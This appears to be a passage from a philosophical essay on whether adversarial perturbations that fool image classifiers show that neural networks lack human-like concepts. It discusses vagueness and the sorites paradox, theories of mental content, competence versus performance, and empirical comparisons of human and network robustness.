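The unequal search can't explain the whole difference between human and network errors. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment with a budget of two grey levels, neither the people nor the network they were compared with faced a white-box search. The perturbations still moved people only 2 points above guessing, while they moved the network 35 points above it. The network was probably more similar than people were to the networks used to find the perturbations, but the similarity would have to be strong to account for a difference that large.

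There are also good reasons to expect people to be robust. Veerabadran and colleagues think inattention explains only a little of the weak human response. They point instead to people's richer visual experience, the many things they use vision for, their understanding of three-dimensional objects, and the feedback connections in the brain. They cite studies in which networks became more robust when researchers gave them similar advantages, such as more training data or several tasks to learn at once.

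People may well, then, have no errors very close to clear pictures. An upper bound of 30 is compatible with a true threshold of 3 or of 29. Someone could object after every failed search that it wasn't thorough enough, so it matters how much a better search could plausibly achieve. If a better search made perturbations 2.7 times as effective on people, as it did for the monkey's neurons, and the size needed fell in proportion, the human threshold would drop from 30 to about 11. That is still about seven times the size that made the standard bird network fail almost completely. This very rough calculation suggests that the search would have to improve much more than this to remove the gap with standard networks. The twofold gap with robustified networks looks far less secure.

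Guo and colleagues suggest finding out by repeating their monkey procedure with human judgments. Researchers would show people perturbed pictures, refit the model to their answers, and search again, repeating these steps until the perturbations stopped improving. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) did part of this. It trained a model on people's judgments of whether an image was a digit, then used the model to help generate images that different people read as different digits. It collected 123,000 responses from 246 people, so experiments on this scale are feasible, although the images were entirely new rather than small perturbations of existing ones. If the human threshold stopped falling while the model kept getting better at predicting people's answers, that would be much stronger evidence of human robustness than any single failed attack.

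## What a misclassification shows about having a concept

The exact distance between human and network thresholds would matter less if a single error on an ordinary-looking picture showed that a classifier lacks a concept. Many people find it natural to believe that it does, because it seems that nothing with the concept of a panda could label one of two identical-looking pictures a panda and the other a gibbon.

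### Things that look alike

Two philosophers turned this intuition into a principle in 1975, while writing about vague words such as "red" and "heap", which have no sharp boundaries. Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, asked what follows if people can tell whether something is red just by looking. If someone sees no difference in colour between two objects and has called one of them red, they must accept that the other is red too, because they couldn't tell by looking if it weren't. Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, called a word tolerant if some amount of change is always too small to affect whether it applies. An observational word, which people apply purely by how things look, sound or feel, seems bound to tolerate any change that nobody can perceive.

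Wright adds a point similar to the argument from brittleness. If someone couldn't tell two objects apart but still doubted whether the same colour word applied to both, we would take the doubt as a sign that they didn't understand the word.

But a network can distinguish the two panda images, because its inputs are lists of numbers and the two lists differ. Tolerance ties a speaker's labels to the differences that speaker can perceive, so the network violates the principle only relative to human eyesight. Human eyesight is a reasonable standard for the human concept, but the network isn't confused in the way Wright's speaker is.

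"Panda" is also less observational than "red", because a perfect robot panda would look like a panda without being one. Labels for pictures are closer to observational, since people decide what a picture shows by looking at it. Wright's examples are tolerant for different reasons. People judge heaps at a glance, so removing one grain can't turn a heap into a non-heap. One heartbeat can't end a childhood, because it would be unfair to make rights and duties depend on so small a change. *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox* (Wright, 1987) later limited the original diagnosis to a small class of cases.

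### A chain of pictures from cat to dog

No classifier with fixed labels can obey the strict principle. Take a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, and blend them in N steps:

picture k = (1 − k/N) × cat + (k/N) × dog

Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance, so blending one into the other in 130 steps changes the picture by about 1 at each step. That is a root-mean-square change of two thirds of a grey level per pixel value. People in Guo and colleagues' test couldn't detect differences of this size. If some steps turned out to be visible, smaller steps would fix that.

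Any fixed rule that labels every picture either "cat" or "dog" and gets both ends of the chain right must label some picture "cat" and the next one "dog", even though nobody can tell the two apart. A third label, such as "unclear", only adds another place where this happens.

Philosophers call such a chain a sorites series, from the Greek word for "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle probably goes back to Eubulides in the 4th century BC. Under strict tolerance, the label "cat" would apply even to the photograph of the dog. Dummett concluded that people cannot consistently apply any word by this principle as long as unnoticeable differences can add up to noticeable ones. In his view, people avoid contradicting themselves only because nobody applies the principle far enough. Wright compares this to a tax system that works partly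 because citizens don't exploit its loopholes. Most philosophers of vagueness think the paradox has a solution, and many deny that every step preserves the label.

Dummett also gives an example of a label that depends only on looking and still isn't tolerant. A clock's minute hand jumps 6 minutes of arc every second, and people can't see a turn smaller than 24 minutes. The hand looks unmoved after one, two and three seconds, but after four seconds it has visibly moved, even though its positions at three and four seconds look the same. The description "looks as it did at the start" therefore has a sharp boundary between two positions that look alike. A classifier that compared each picture with a stored photograph of a cat would have the same kind of boundary without being faulty.

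People who went through the chain one picture at a time would also have to switch labels somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Diana Raffman that when people switch, they also become inclined to relabel the last few items they saw. The boundary would then move, so two neighbours considered together would always get the same label. A standard network can't do this, since it labels each picture separately with fixed parameters. People and networks may therefore treat borderline cases differently, but a panda in plain view isn't a borderline case.

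### Margins around clear cases

A label change caused by a difference people can't see is therefore not a defect in itself. The problem with standard networks is that their labels can change even very close to clear photographs. In the blended chain, people would probably switch labels somewhere in the ambiguous middle, tens of units from either photograph. For a standard network, there is often a differently labelled picture within 1.5 to 4 units of a perfectly clear photograph.

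A graded version of tolerance captures this better. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* notes that some cognitive psychologists treat vague concepts as a matter of graded similarity instead of strict membership. Similarly, we could require that a small change in a picture change a classifier's confidence only slightly. A classifier can satisfy this requirement, because its confidence in "dog" could rise by an average of 0.8 percentage points at each of the 130 steps. The panda perturbation had an ℓ2 size of at most about 1.5, which at that rate would change confidence by about one percentage point, but it made GoogLeNet almost fully confident in "gibbon".

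The philosopher Timothy Williamson's margin-for-error principle does not show that a network with a tiny margin was right about the original panda only by luck, though it might suggest so. The principle holds that someone can know that an object is blue only if objects of very slightly different colour are also blue, since otherwise a correct answer is a lucky one. This condition concerns the objects, and slightly altered pictures of a panda still show a panda, even though the network's answer changes.

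The network also could not easily have been wrong. Random changes to the pixel values mostly cancel out, as they did for the linear classifier, so ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to produce the error.

A tiny margin doesn't make errors common, so it counts against having a concept only if having one requires a correct answer even in the worst nearby case. When people credit each other with concepts, they seem to require only correct answers in nearly all the cases that come up.

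### What makes an answer a mistake

Everyone who has a concept sometimes misapplies it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, allows for this by requiring only that someone who has learned a concept can decide "(relatively) competently" whether it applies. But it is hard to say when errors are too many or too serious for someone to count as having the concept.

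Philosophers of mind faced a related difficulty, called the disjunction problem, in explaining what gives thoughts their meaning. On the simplest causal theory, a symbol in someone's mind means "cow" because cows cause it. A horse seen on a dark night may also cause it. We would like to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a cow, but if the symbol means whatever causes it, it means "cow, or horse on a dark night", and the person is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* attributes the best-known form of the problem to Jerry Fodor in 1984.

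The same choice comes up when a network labels an altered panda "gibbon". The label may mean "gibbon" to the network, in which case the network has misapplied it but must have some understanding of what a gibbon is. Or it may mean "gibbon, or panda with a certain pattern on it", in which case the network has correctly applied an unfamiliar concept. The argument from brittleness works only if the answer is wrong and the network lacks the concept, and it is not obvious how both can be true.

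The word "gibbon" may get its meaning from the engineers, just as a red octagon means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does. If so, the network's answer is wrong by the engineers' standard, whatever goes on inside the network, and the error need not show which concept the network has, if it has any.

Saul Kripke showed in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) how general the problem is. He argued that the answers people are disposed to give don't fix what they mean by "plus", because a disposition determines what someone will answer, not what they should answer. Some people are disposed to forget to carry when they add long numbers. If their dispositions fixed what they meant, they would be performing some other operation perfectly rather than adding badly. Counting only dispositions "under ideal conditions" doesn't help unless we can describe those conditions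 without saying that they are the ones in which people answer correctly. Wright had described a similar doubt in 1975. Two people can agree on the wording of a rule and then sincerely apply it in conflicting ways, and it is unclear what would make any one account of the rule they were following correct.

A standard network's parameters fix a label for every possible picture, so its dispositions are completely known. If we define its concepts by those labels, it never makes a mistake. By the same reasoning, the people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments who labeled altered dogs as another animal weren't mistaken either, because their concept of that animal would include suitably altered dogs. Hardly anyone would accept this, so we need another way to distinguish errors from correct answers.

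### Errors in good conditions

A popular solution is to count only what happens in normal conditions. If the light is good, the animal is close and nothing is in the way, horses don't cause the symbol for cows, so mistaking a horse for a cow on a dark night doesn't affect what the symbol means. Fred Dretske's version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) relied on a learning period, in which a teacher corrects the learner until only cows produce the symbol. The symbol means whatever it responds to by the end of that period, and later misuses are errors. Ruth Millikan appealed to evolution instead. Her Normal conditions (with a capital N) are the ones that explain how a mechanism's ancestors did the job for which natural selection preserved them. These conditions needn't be common. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one explains why sperm exist.

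The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this approach, someone who confuses foxes with dogs in normal viewing conditions may not have the concept of a dog, but only a broader concept that covers the whole dog family.

The size disanalogy is strongest as a point about viewing conditions. People misclassify perturbed pictures in poor conditions, such as a very brief glimpse or a perturbation heavy enough to spoil the picture, so their errors reveal little about their concepts. Errors by standard networks reveal a lot about what the networks have learned, because they occur on sharp, well-lit, unobstructed pictures. On this version, a small perturbation matters because it leaves the viewing conditions good, and it makes little difference whether the gap between people and networks is tenfold or fiftyfold.

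However, people can have a concept and still misapply it in good conditions. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. His mistake wasn't caused by poor light or lack of time, yet it seems right to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, and so had the concept. Burge adds that if the man had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, his belief would have been true, but about a different condition. So which concept he has depends partly on how other people use the word.

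An image classifier isn't much like this patient. He has many true beliefs about arthritis, intends to use the word as doctors do, and changes his mind when they correct him. A classifier has only its labels, and it can't defer to anyone while it is labelling a picture, although adversarial training is a kind of correction. The patient was also mistaken about an unusual case and would have had no trouble with a swollen knuckle, whereas the panda photograph is a very clear case. Burge's example shows that an error in good conditions doesn't prove that a concept is missing, but it gives us no reason to think that a network has one.

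### Whether an optimized picture is a normal condition

The strongest version of the disanalogy also assumes that conditions are normal for the network when it receives a perturbed picture. They look normal to people, but whether they are normal for a network depends on what "normal" means.

"Normal" could mean familiar. Freiesleben notes that the data don't determine a best answer for inputs that have no chance of occurring, and that some attacks test networks on exactly such inputs, where they have to extrapolate. By this standard, a perturbed picture is abnormal, but how unfamiliar it is is hard to judge, since almost every new photograph is unlike any that came before. The perturbed picture is also much closer to an ordinary photograph than ordinary photographs are to one another, although a small change of a kind no camera produces may still make a picture entirely unfamiliar.

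On Millikan's approach, we would ask which conditions explain the network's success. Training kept the parameters that reduced errors on the training pictures, so the Normal conditions are presumably those of training. A standard network never encountered perturbations that someone had searched for, so we would excuse its errors on them, even though it fails almost every time. A robustified network did encounter them in training, so we would count its remaining errors against it. Anyone who thinks that brittleness reveals a missing concept will find this backwards.

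Dretske's learning period raises a similar puzzle. Fodor objected that if the learner had seen a horse on a dark night during this period, they would have called it a cow then too, so the learning period can't have fixed the meaning as "cow" and nothing else. Adversarial training does include misleading pictures in the learning period, with their correct labels, and the network learns to classify many of them correctly.

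Causal theorists also have to exclude stranger causes, such as an electrode in the brain that makes someone think of a dog. Nobody would conclude that the person lacks the concept of a dog. A white-box search resembles the electrode in that it uses complete knowledge of the network's internals to work out how to produce a chosen answer. But the perturbation arrives by the normal route, as part of a picture, and it can often fool other networks whose internals were not used in the search. It therefore seems to be an intermediate case between the electrode and a mistake made on a dark night.

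Pictures optimized to fool the visual system aren't normal for people either. The nearest thing in nature is camouflage, which evolved to fool predators, and someone who mistakes a stick insect for a twig in broad daylight still has the concept of a twig. If we exclude optimized pictures as abnormal, we have to exclude them for both people and networks, and the argument from brittleness loses its main evidence. If we include them, we also have to count the human errors that Gaziv and colleagues found.

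To keep the disanalogy, we need a standard that treats small optimized perturbations as normal and large ones as abnormal. The obvious choice is how clean the picture looks to people. This makes sense if we want to know whether a network could take over a person's job of labelling pictures, but it is much harder to justify if we want to know what the network's labels mean, because it uses human perception to decide which conditions are normal for the network.

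Fodor rejected normal conditions altogether. One reason, which Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content*, is that a thought about horses can lead to a thought about cows without anything having gone wrong. Fodor proposed instead that a horse can cause the symbol for "cow" only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but cows could still cause it if horses stopped.

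Networks may pass a rough version of this test. Adversarial training makes perturbations much less likely to produce the label "gibbon", while real gibbons still produce it. Removing the response to real gibbons while keeping the response to perturbations seems harder. In the experiments that Buckner discusses, networks trained only on adversarial images classified natural pictures well, so even a network that learned a label from perturbations applied it to the real thing. If this is the right way to apply Fodor's test, the label means "gibbon" and applying it to the altered panda is simply a mistake. The evidence is indirect, because it compares differently trained networks, whereas the test requires cutting one connection in a single network. Boghossian also argues that Fodor's theory still implies a possible situation in which only cows cause the symbol, and so faces the main problem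 with appealing to normal conditions.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists face a practical version of the same problem when they test infants or animals. They distinguish competence, which is what a creature knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their toys because they have poor control over their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. The evidence is that they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects that rest on a surface.

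Better tests can reveal hidden competence in adults too. *Can you hear me now?* looked at spoken commands that engineers had distorted so that a speech-recognition program could still follow them but they sounded like noise to people. In earlier research, nobody managed to transcribe the recordings. In five experiments with 100 people each, Lepori and Firestone gave participants easier ways to show what they had understood. The participants could tell the distorted speech from the same recordings played backwards, finish common phrases that began in distorted speech, and solve simple sums. Testing only transcription had made people and the program look more different than they were.

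This distinction could excuse any failure, because whenever a network gets something wrong, its defenders can say that it had the knowledge but something else got in the way. Kripke's objection to ideal conditions also applies, since "ideal" may end up meaning "whatever conditions produce the right answer".

Firestone replies that some failures remain even after researchers make every reasonable allowance. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language, because chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for speech. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract wasn't what kept him from learning a language. Firestone's example for machines comes from a 2018 study of nine convolutional networks, which had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The shapes were easy to see, there were only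 two answers, and the networks did well on similar tasks, such as judging whether two shapes touched. They still performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network didn't do significantly better than chance after a million.

These examples show that the distinction doesn't have to excuse every failure, but they don't provide a rule for new cases. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) offer one in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. A failure reflects on the competence itself if it comes from the same parts of the system that explain its normal successes, and reflects an outside obstacle if it comes from parts that play no role in them. The paper is about language models, but nothing in the rule is specific to language.

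By this rule, brittleness seems to count against standard networks. In the linear classifier, the perturbation works through the same weights that produce the right answer for ordinary pictures. In the experiments with adversarial training images, the patterns that mislead networks also help them classify natural pictures. A person's error after a glimpse counts less against them, because the time limit cut short the looking that normally leads to a correct answer. But the rule doesn't excuse all human errors. If a perturbation gives a cat dog-like features, it misleads people through the same features they normally use to recognize dogs.

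The rule might still excuse a network in one case. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for a type of arithmetic but kept giving wrong answers because memorized examples interfered. An image classifier could likewise have a sound way of recognizing pandas by their shape, and a separate sensitivity to texture that sometimes overrides it. Freiesleben offers a similar diagnosis, that networks often fail to learn which features should take priority. The animal's shape should overrule the texture of its fur, however much the texture suggests a gibbon.

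To support this excuse, researchers would have to find the shape-based method inside the same network, without retraining it, and show that the method gives the right answer once they switch off the interference. Firestone reports that networks began to classify by shape when researchers trained them on pictures with misleading textures, and takes this to mean that they could have done so all along. But the new training changed their parameters. The result shows that such networks can learn to rely on shape, as a child who can't read can learn to read, but not that the original networks already had the competence.

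Using texture isn't a failure in itself. Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system lacks a real ability because it does things differently from people. Whether it has the ability depends on how general and flexible its method is. An unfamiliar method that works for any two numbers could be a grasp of addition, but a table of memorized sums isn't. Brittleness matters here because a method that fails on pictures very close to ones it handles well isn't very general, at least by human standards.

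### Who sets the right answer

With large perturbations, the hardest part is often deciding whether an answer is wrong, which we have so far assumed is clear. If someone alters a photograph of a cat until everyone calls it a dog, it is unclear whether people have made a mistake or the picture now shows a dog.

On one view, a picture's origin determines what it is a picture of. The philosopher Dennis Stampe, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, asked what makes a photograph of one identical twin a picture of Judy and not of her sister Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Resemblance can't explain it, since the twins look the same. By this standard, the altered photograph is still a photograph of a cat, and everyone who calls it a dog is wrong. Elsayed and colleagues in effect use this standard when they keep the original label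 as the right answer.

On another view, a picture shows whatever people see in it. People as a group therefore can't be wrong about what it shows, although individuals can, for example because they weren't paying attention.

| | A cat picture that everyone now calls a dog | A panda picture that only a network calls a gibbon |
|---|---|---|
| Origin decides | People are wrong | The network is wrong |
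| Appearance to people decides | People are right | The network is wrong |

The reductio depends on the first row, because it relies on people making genuine mistakes. Under the second row, people are more robust than networks partly by definition.

Neither standard, origin or appearance, works for perturbations of every size. A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 130 could turn the photograph of the cat into an exact copy of the photograph of the dog, and it would be absurd to say that the result shows a cat because it was made from a photograph of one. Appearance works poorly as a standard when the change is small. If a forger retouches a few details of a portrait of Judy so that everyone takes her for someone else, it is natural to say that they have been fooled.

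We can't solve this by picking a perturbation size beyond which it no longer matters what the picture originally showed. Any size we picked would be one step in a series of unnoticeable changes from cat to dog, and no single step seems able to stop a picture from showing a cat. For Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations of size 30, there may be no fact about whether people misread the pictures or the pictures came to show something else.

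This suggests a better reason to care about perturbation size than the disanalogy gives. A small perturbation doesn't change the right answer, so a new label is clearly an error. Wichmann and Geirhos chose their 1% limit partly for this reason. With a larger perturbation, a new label could mean either that the classifier failed or that the right answer changed, whether the classifier is a network or a person.

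Comparing people's answers directly with a network's avoids much of the difficulty. For many of the pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues set aside as invalid, most labellers chose the same new label as the network. Whether that label was right depends on whether a picture should be labelled by its origin or its appearance, but people and the network agreed in either case, so these pictures can't be evidence that the network's categories differ from people's.

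## When a difference of degree is a difference in kind

People who cite the gap in perturbation size usually mean more than that networks are less reliable. Someone with blurred vision misclassifies more pictures than someone with good eyesight, but nobody concludes that the two have different concepts of a panda. For the size disanalogy to work, the gap has to show that networks' concepts differ from people's in kind, not just in degree.

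Two things differ in degree if both have some property and one has more of it, as a hot bath has more heat than a warm one. They differ in kind if one has a property that the other lacks altogether. A magnet attracts iron, for instance, and a piece of wood doesn't.

### Darwin's claim and Adler's distinction

The best-known dispute over degree and kind is about animals. Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between people and other animals was "one of degree and not of kind". He also called it "enormous", in a passage that Penn (2011) quotes in *why are we so odd?*, and thought it would remain immense even if an ape had improved as much as dogs have over wolves. So a difference can be huge and still be one of degree, and a tenfold gap in perturbation size isn't evidence of a difference in kind just because it is large.

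In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to treat the difference between human and animal minds as one of degree. They base their case on a specific ability, reasoning about relations as a system of symbols and rules can, rather than on a measured distance, and argue that other animals fall far short of it. For example, someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog", because the same parts fit together in a new order. Yet the abstract describes a "discontinuity in the degree" to which species approximate such a system, which shows how hard it is to keep differences of degree and differences in kind apart.

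Suddendorf (2008) replied that the discontinuity between human and animal minds is an accident of history, and that it seems so large because all our closest relatives, the other hominids, are extinct.

In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), the philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished three types of difference in kind. A difference in kind is merely apparent if it is a large difference of degree with the intermediate cases missing. A real difference in kind is superficial if it comes from crossing a threshold of degree. Steam expands to fill a room and ice doesn't, for example, because steam's molecules have more energy. A real difference in kind is radical if one thing contains an ingredient that the other lacks. Adler wanted to know whether human thought needs an immaterial ingredient. For networks, the candidates are more ordinary, such as the feedback connections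 that brains have and most image classifiers don't.

"Superficial" is a slightly unfortunate word, since a superficial difference can matter a great deal, as the difference between water and steam does. If networks were on the far side of some threshold, it would be fair to say that their concepts differ from ours in kind, even if more of the same training could move them across it.

### Whether two systems can partly share a concept

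All this assumes that concepts can be more or less alike, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. If they can, it is natural to say that a person and a network that agree about 95% of pictures mostly share the concept of a panda.

On Paul Churchland's view, each neuron or network unit supplies one axis of a space, and each picture produces a point in that space. Pictures of pandas end up in one region and pictures of gibbons in another. Two systems have similar concepts to the extent that their regions are similarly placed.

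Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that positions can only be compared on shared axes. If one of the axes in your head stands for furriness, the corresponding axis in mine has to stand for furriness too, not just something like it. Similarity between concepts would then depend on some contents being identical, which the appeal to similarity was supposed to avoid. Likewise, if we share most of our beliefs about pandas, then some of our beliefs are identical, and so are the concepts in them.

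Churchland replied in 1998 that we can compare how items are arranged in each space without matching any axes. He relied on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who measured the distance between every pair of items in each of two networks and correlated the two lists of distances. For the nine animal categories in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, each list would have 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 distances, even if the two systems had quite different numbers of units.

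This answers the worry about axes, but a matching arrangement doesn't guarantee a matching subject. Nine wines could in principle have the same 36 distances as nine animals. This is less of a concern here because people and networks are responding to the same photographs.

Neither Churchland's view nor Fodor's lets us infer a difference in kind from the size of a perturbation alone. If Churchland is right, similarity is a matter of degree, and we still need a threshold below which it is too low. If Fodor is right, two systems either share a concept or don't, but that depends on how the symbol is connected to pandas, and a system with a tiny margin could have the right connection.

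### Why size alone leaves the question open

Suppose two classifiers recognize pandas by the same two features, the shape of the animal and the texture of its fur:

score = a × shape + b × texture

Both features equal 1 for a clear picture of a panda, and each classifier answers "panda" whenever the score is above 0. Suppose also that a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1 can lower the texture feature by up to 1, but the shape feature by only 0.03. If the two features depend on separate patterns of pixel changes, the margin is

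margin = 1 / √((0.03a)² + b²)

A classifier that relies 97% on shape and 3% on texture has a margin of about 24, compared with about 2.5 for one that relies 60% on shape and 40% on texture. The two classifiers differ only in how much weight they give to the same features, but their margins differ nearly tenfold, which is about as large as the gap between people and standard networks.

A third classifier could identify pandas by detecting bamboo and ignore the animal. If a perturbation of size 1 can lower its bamboo feature by only 0.04, its margin is 25, almost the same as that of the classifier that relies on shape, but it will misclassify an image of an empty bamboo grove as a panda.

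Something like the third case has happened in practice. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It got 99.95% right, while people got about 88%. It coped with curved outlines and extra distracting lines, but its accuracy fell nearly to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, which should make no difference to anyone who understands what "closed" means. Another network, which could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached almost 90%, so the task didn't require following the outline around. Funke and colleagues add that proving a network doesn't understand the concept is just as hard as proving that it does.

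So we need to know more than the size of the gap. Adler's distinction suggests four questions.

1. Do both systems use the same features, only with different weights?
2. Does a single perturbation push both towards the same label?
3. Can a gradual change in training remove the gap?
4. Does crossing some size bring new behaviour?

If the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, the difference looks like one of degree. In the example above, a yes to the second question follows from a yes to the first, because lowering the texture feature lowers both scores, though one much more than the other. A yes to the last question would point to a superficial difference in kind.

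### Do people and networks use the same features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the best evidence that they don't. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

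average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done the worst that the perturbation budget allows:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.5. If an attacker can shift the feature by only 0.1, the second average is 0.4 and the feature is robust. If an attacker can shift it by 2, the second average is −1.5 and the feature points to the wrong label. Ordinary training treats both kinds of feature alike because it only rewards accuracy on ordinary pictures.

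To test whether useful but non-robust features exist in real photographs, the team perturbed every training picture until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. For example, a picture that still looked just like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

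| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures with randomly chosen labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, with every category given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network in the last row scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned what people can see in the pictures would call every dog in the test set a cat, and would score close to zero. The new network must therefore have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to real photographs.

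According to Buckner, Eric Wallace resisted this conclusion by arguing that the first network's knowledge had simply leaked into the second through the labels. Ilyas and colleagues accept that it leaked, but reply that it could only have leaked through non-robust features. Buckner suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which are neither noise nor properties of the pandas. For example, the pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, and you can learn something about the train's motion from the drop, but the horn itself hasn't changed.

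Not every perturbation fools a network by using predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the main results but separates out "adversarial bugs", which use no such pattern. Preetum Nakkiran had already built perturbations from which a new network couldn't learn to classify anything. The errors these perturbations cause look more like plain mistakes.

Networks and people also differ in the range of detail they rely on. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort faint grey photographs into 16 categories. They added noise of a single coarseness at a time, from broad blotches to fine grain, and measured how strong it had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%. Noise lowers accuracy only if it hides something the viewer is using, so the results show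 which range of detail, or channel, each viewer depends on.

The human channel was one octave wide, so its finest patterns were about twice as fine as its coarsest. People use the same narrow band to read letters. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so their finest patterns were from about 5 to more than 60 times as fine as their coarsest. The limits of human eyesight are a less likely explanation here than for the panda perturbation, because people can easily see the broad blotches that disrupt networks much more than they disrupt people. The photographs were greyer and fainter than those most networks train on, which may account for some of the difference.

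Networks use some patterns to which people seem to give no weight. By Adler's definition that is a difference in kind, though not necessarily a deep one, because a weight of zero has nearly the same effect as a weight of 0.001. Buckner compares networks to birds with a fourth type of colour receptor, which can see striking differences in plumage that people can't. It would be odd to conclude from this alone that such a bird can't recognize another bird.

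### Does the same change push both towards the same label?

Gaziv and colleagues' experiments showed that perturbations that fool robustified networks mostly change what people see too. Those that fool standard networks have a real but slight effect on people.

McNeal and Ratan Murty add a prediction about what such perturbations should look like. They computed changes to pictures that should raise or lower activity in a brain area that responds most to faces. When they used a robustified network to compute the changes, the pictures looked more like faces or less like them, depending on the direction of the change. With standard networks, smaller changes were enough, and they looked like nothing in particular. Nobody has yet shown these pictures to people in a scanner.

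A longer-running dispute concerns images made to fool only networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, participants saw "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. In one experiment, people picked the network's label from two options, and 98% of them did so more often than chance. In another, they said what each picture was, choosing from 48 labels, and 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. The researchers concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to how networks will label images.

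Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, noted that these percentages measure the share of participants who agreed with the network, rather than the share of answers that matched. A participant who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they all guessed at random. The average rate of agreement is much lower.

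| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first choice or its second | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guessing the network's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, saying what the picture is | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Matching a label to one of 8 images of static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, 9 labels | 16% | 11.1% |
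| Photographs with a small perturbed patch, 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Perturbed 3D objects, 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images.

In their own experiments, they replaced the random alternatives for ten of the images with labels that fit the picture about as well. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network calls a volcano could also pass for a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. When they made new images of static to fool AlexNet and another network, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

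The replacement labels are a useful test, but it isn't clear to me that they are a fairer one than the random labels. Random labels make it easy for people to agree with the network, because "bagel" fits any round brown blob better than "pinwheel" does. But the researchers chose the competing labels by eye for their resemblance to the image, which comes close to choosing labels that people can't decide between. Both experiments support the claim that people and networks share some coarse cues, like colour and curvature. The network then picks one label out of a thousand with over 99% confidence, and people see nothing in the image that would justify that confidence.

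Dujmović and colleagues also recognized that disagreement between people and a network doesn't by itself show that they process images in fundamentally different ways. Perturbations often fail to transfer even between standard networks, and nobody thinks those networks differ fundamentally. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that such networks' most sensitive directions are nearly unrelated. So Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When given competing labels, people chose the networks' answer slightly less often than chance. This is better evidence of a difference between people and networks as groups than any single network could provide.

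Zhou and Firestone offer a possible explanation for this. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it looks to be a dog. A standard classifier can't draw that distinction, because it must always choose the best label it has. Its "volcano" may only mean "more like a volcano than like anything else on the list". If so, networks lack a way of answering that people have, and it might be possible to add it without changing how the network processes images.

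### Can a gradual change in training remove the gap?

Researchers can build intermediate neural networks, so they don't face Suddendorf's problem of missing hominids. Subramanian and colleagues tested ResNet-50s that differed only in the perturbation budget used in training, in ten steps from 0 to 5. Resistance to attack rose steadily with the budget. In the debate about animals, Wasserman (2008) made a similar suggestion in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, proposing that animals might get further with relational thought if we gave them the experiences that prepare children for it.

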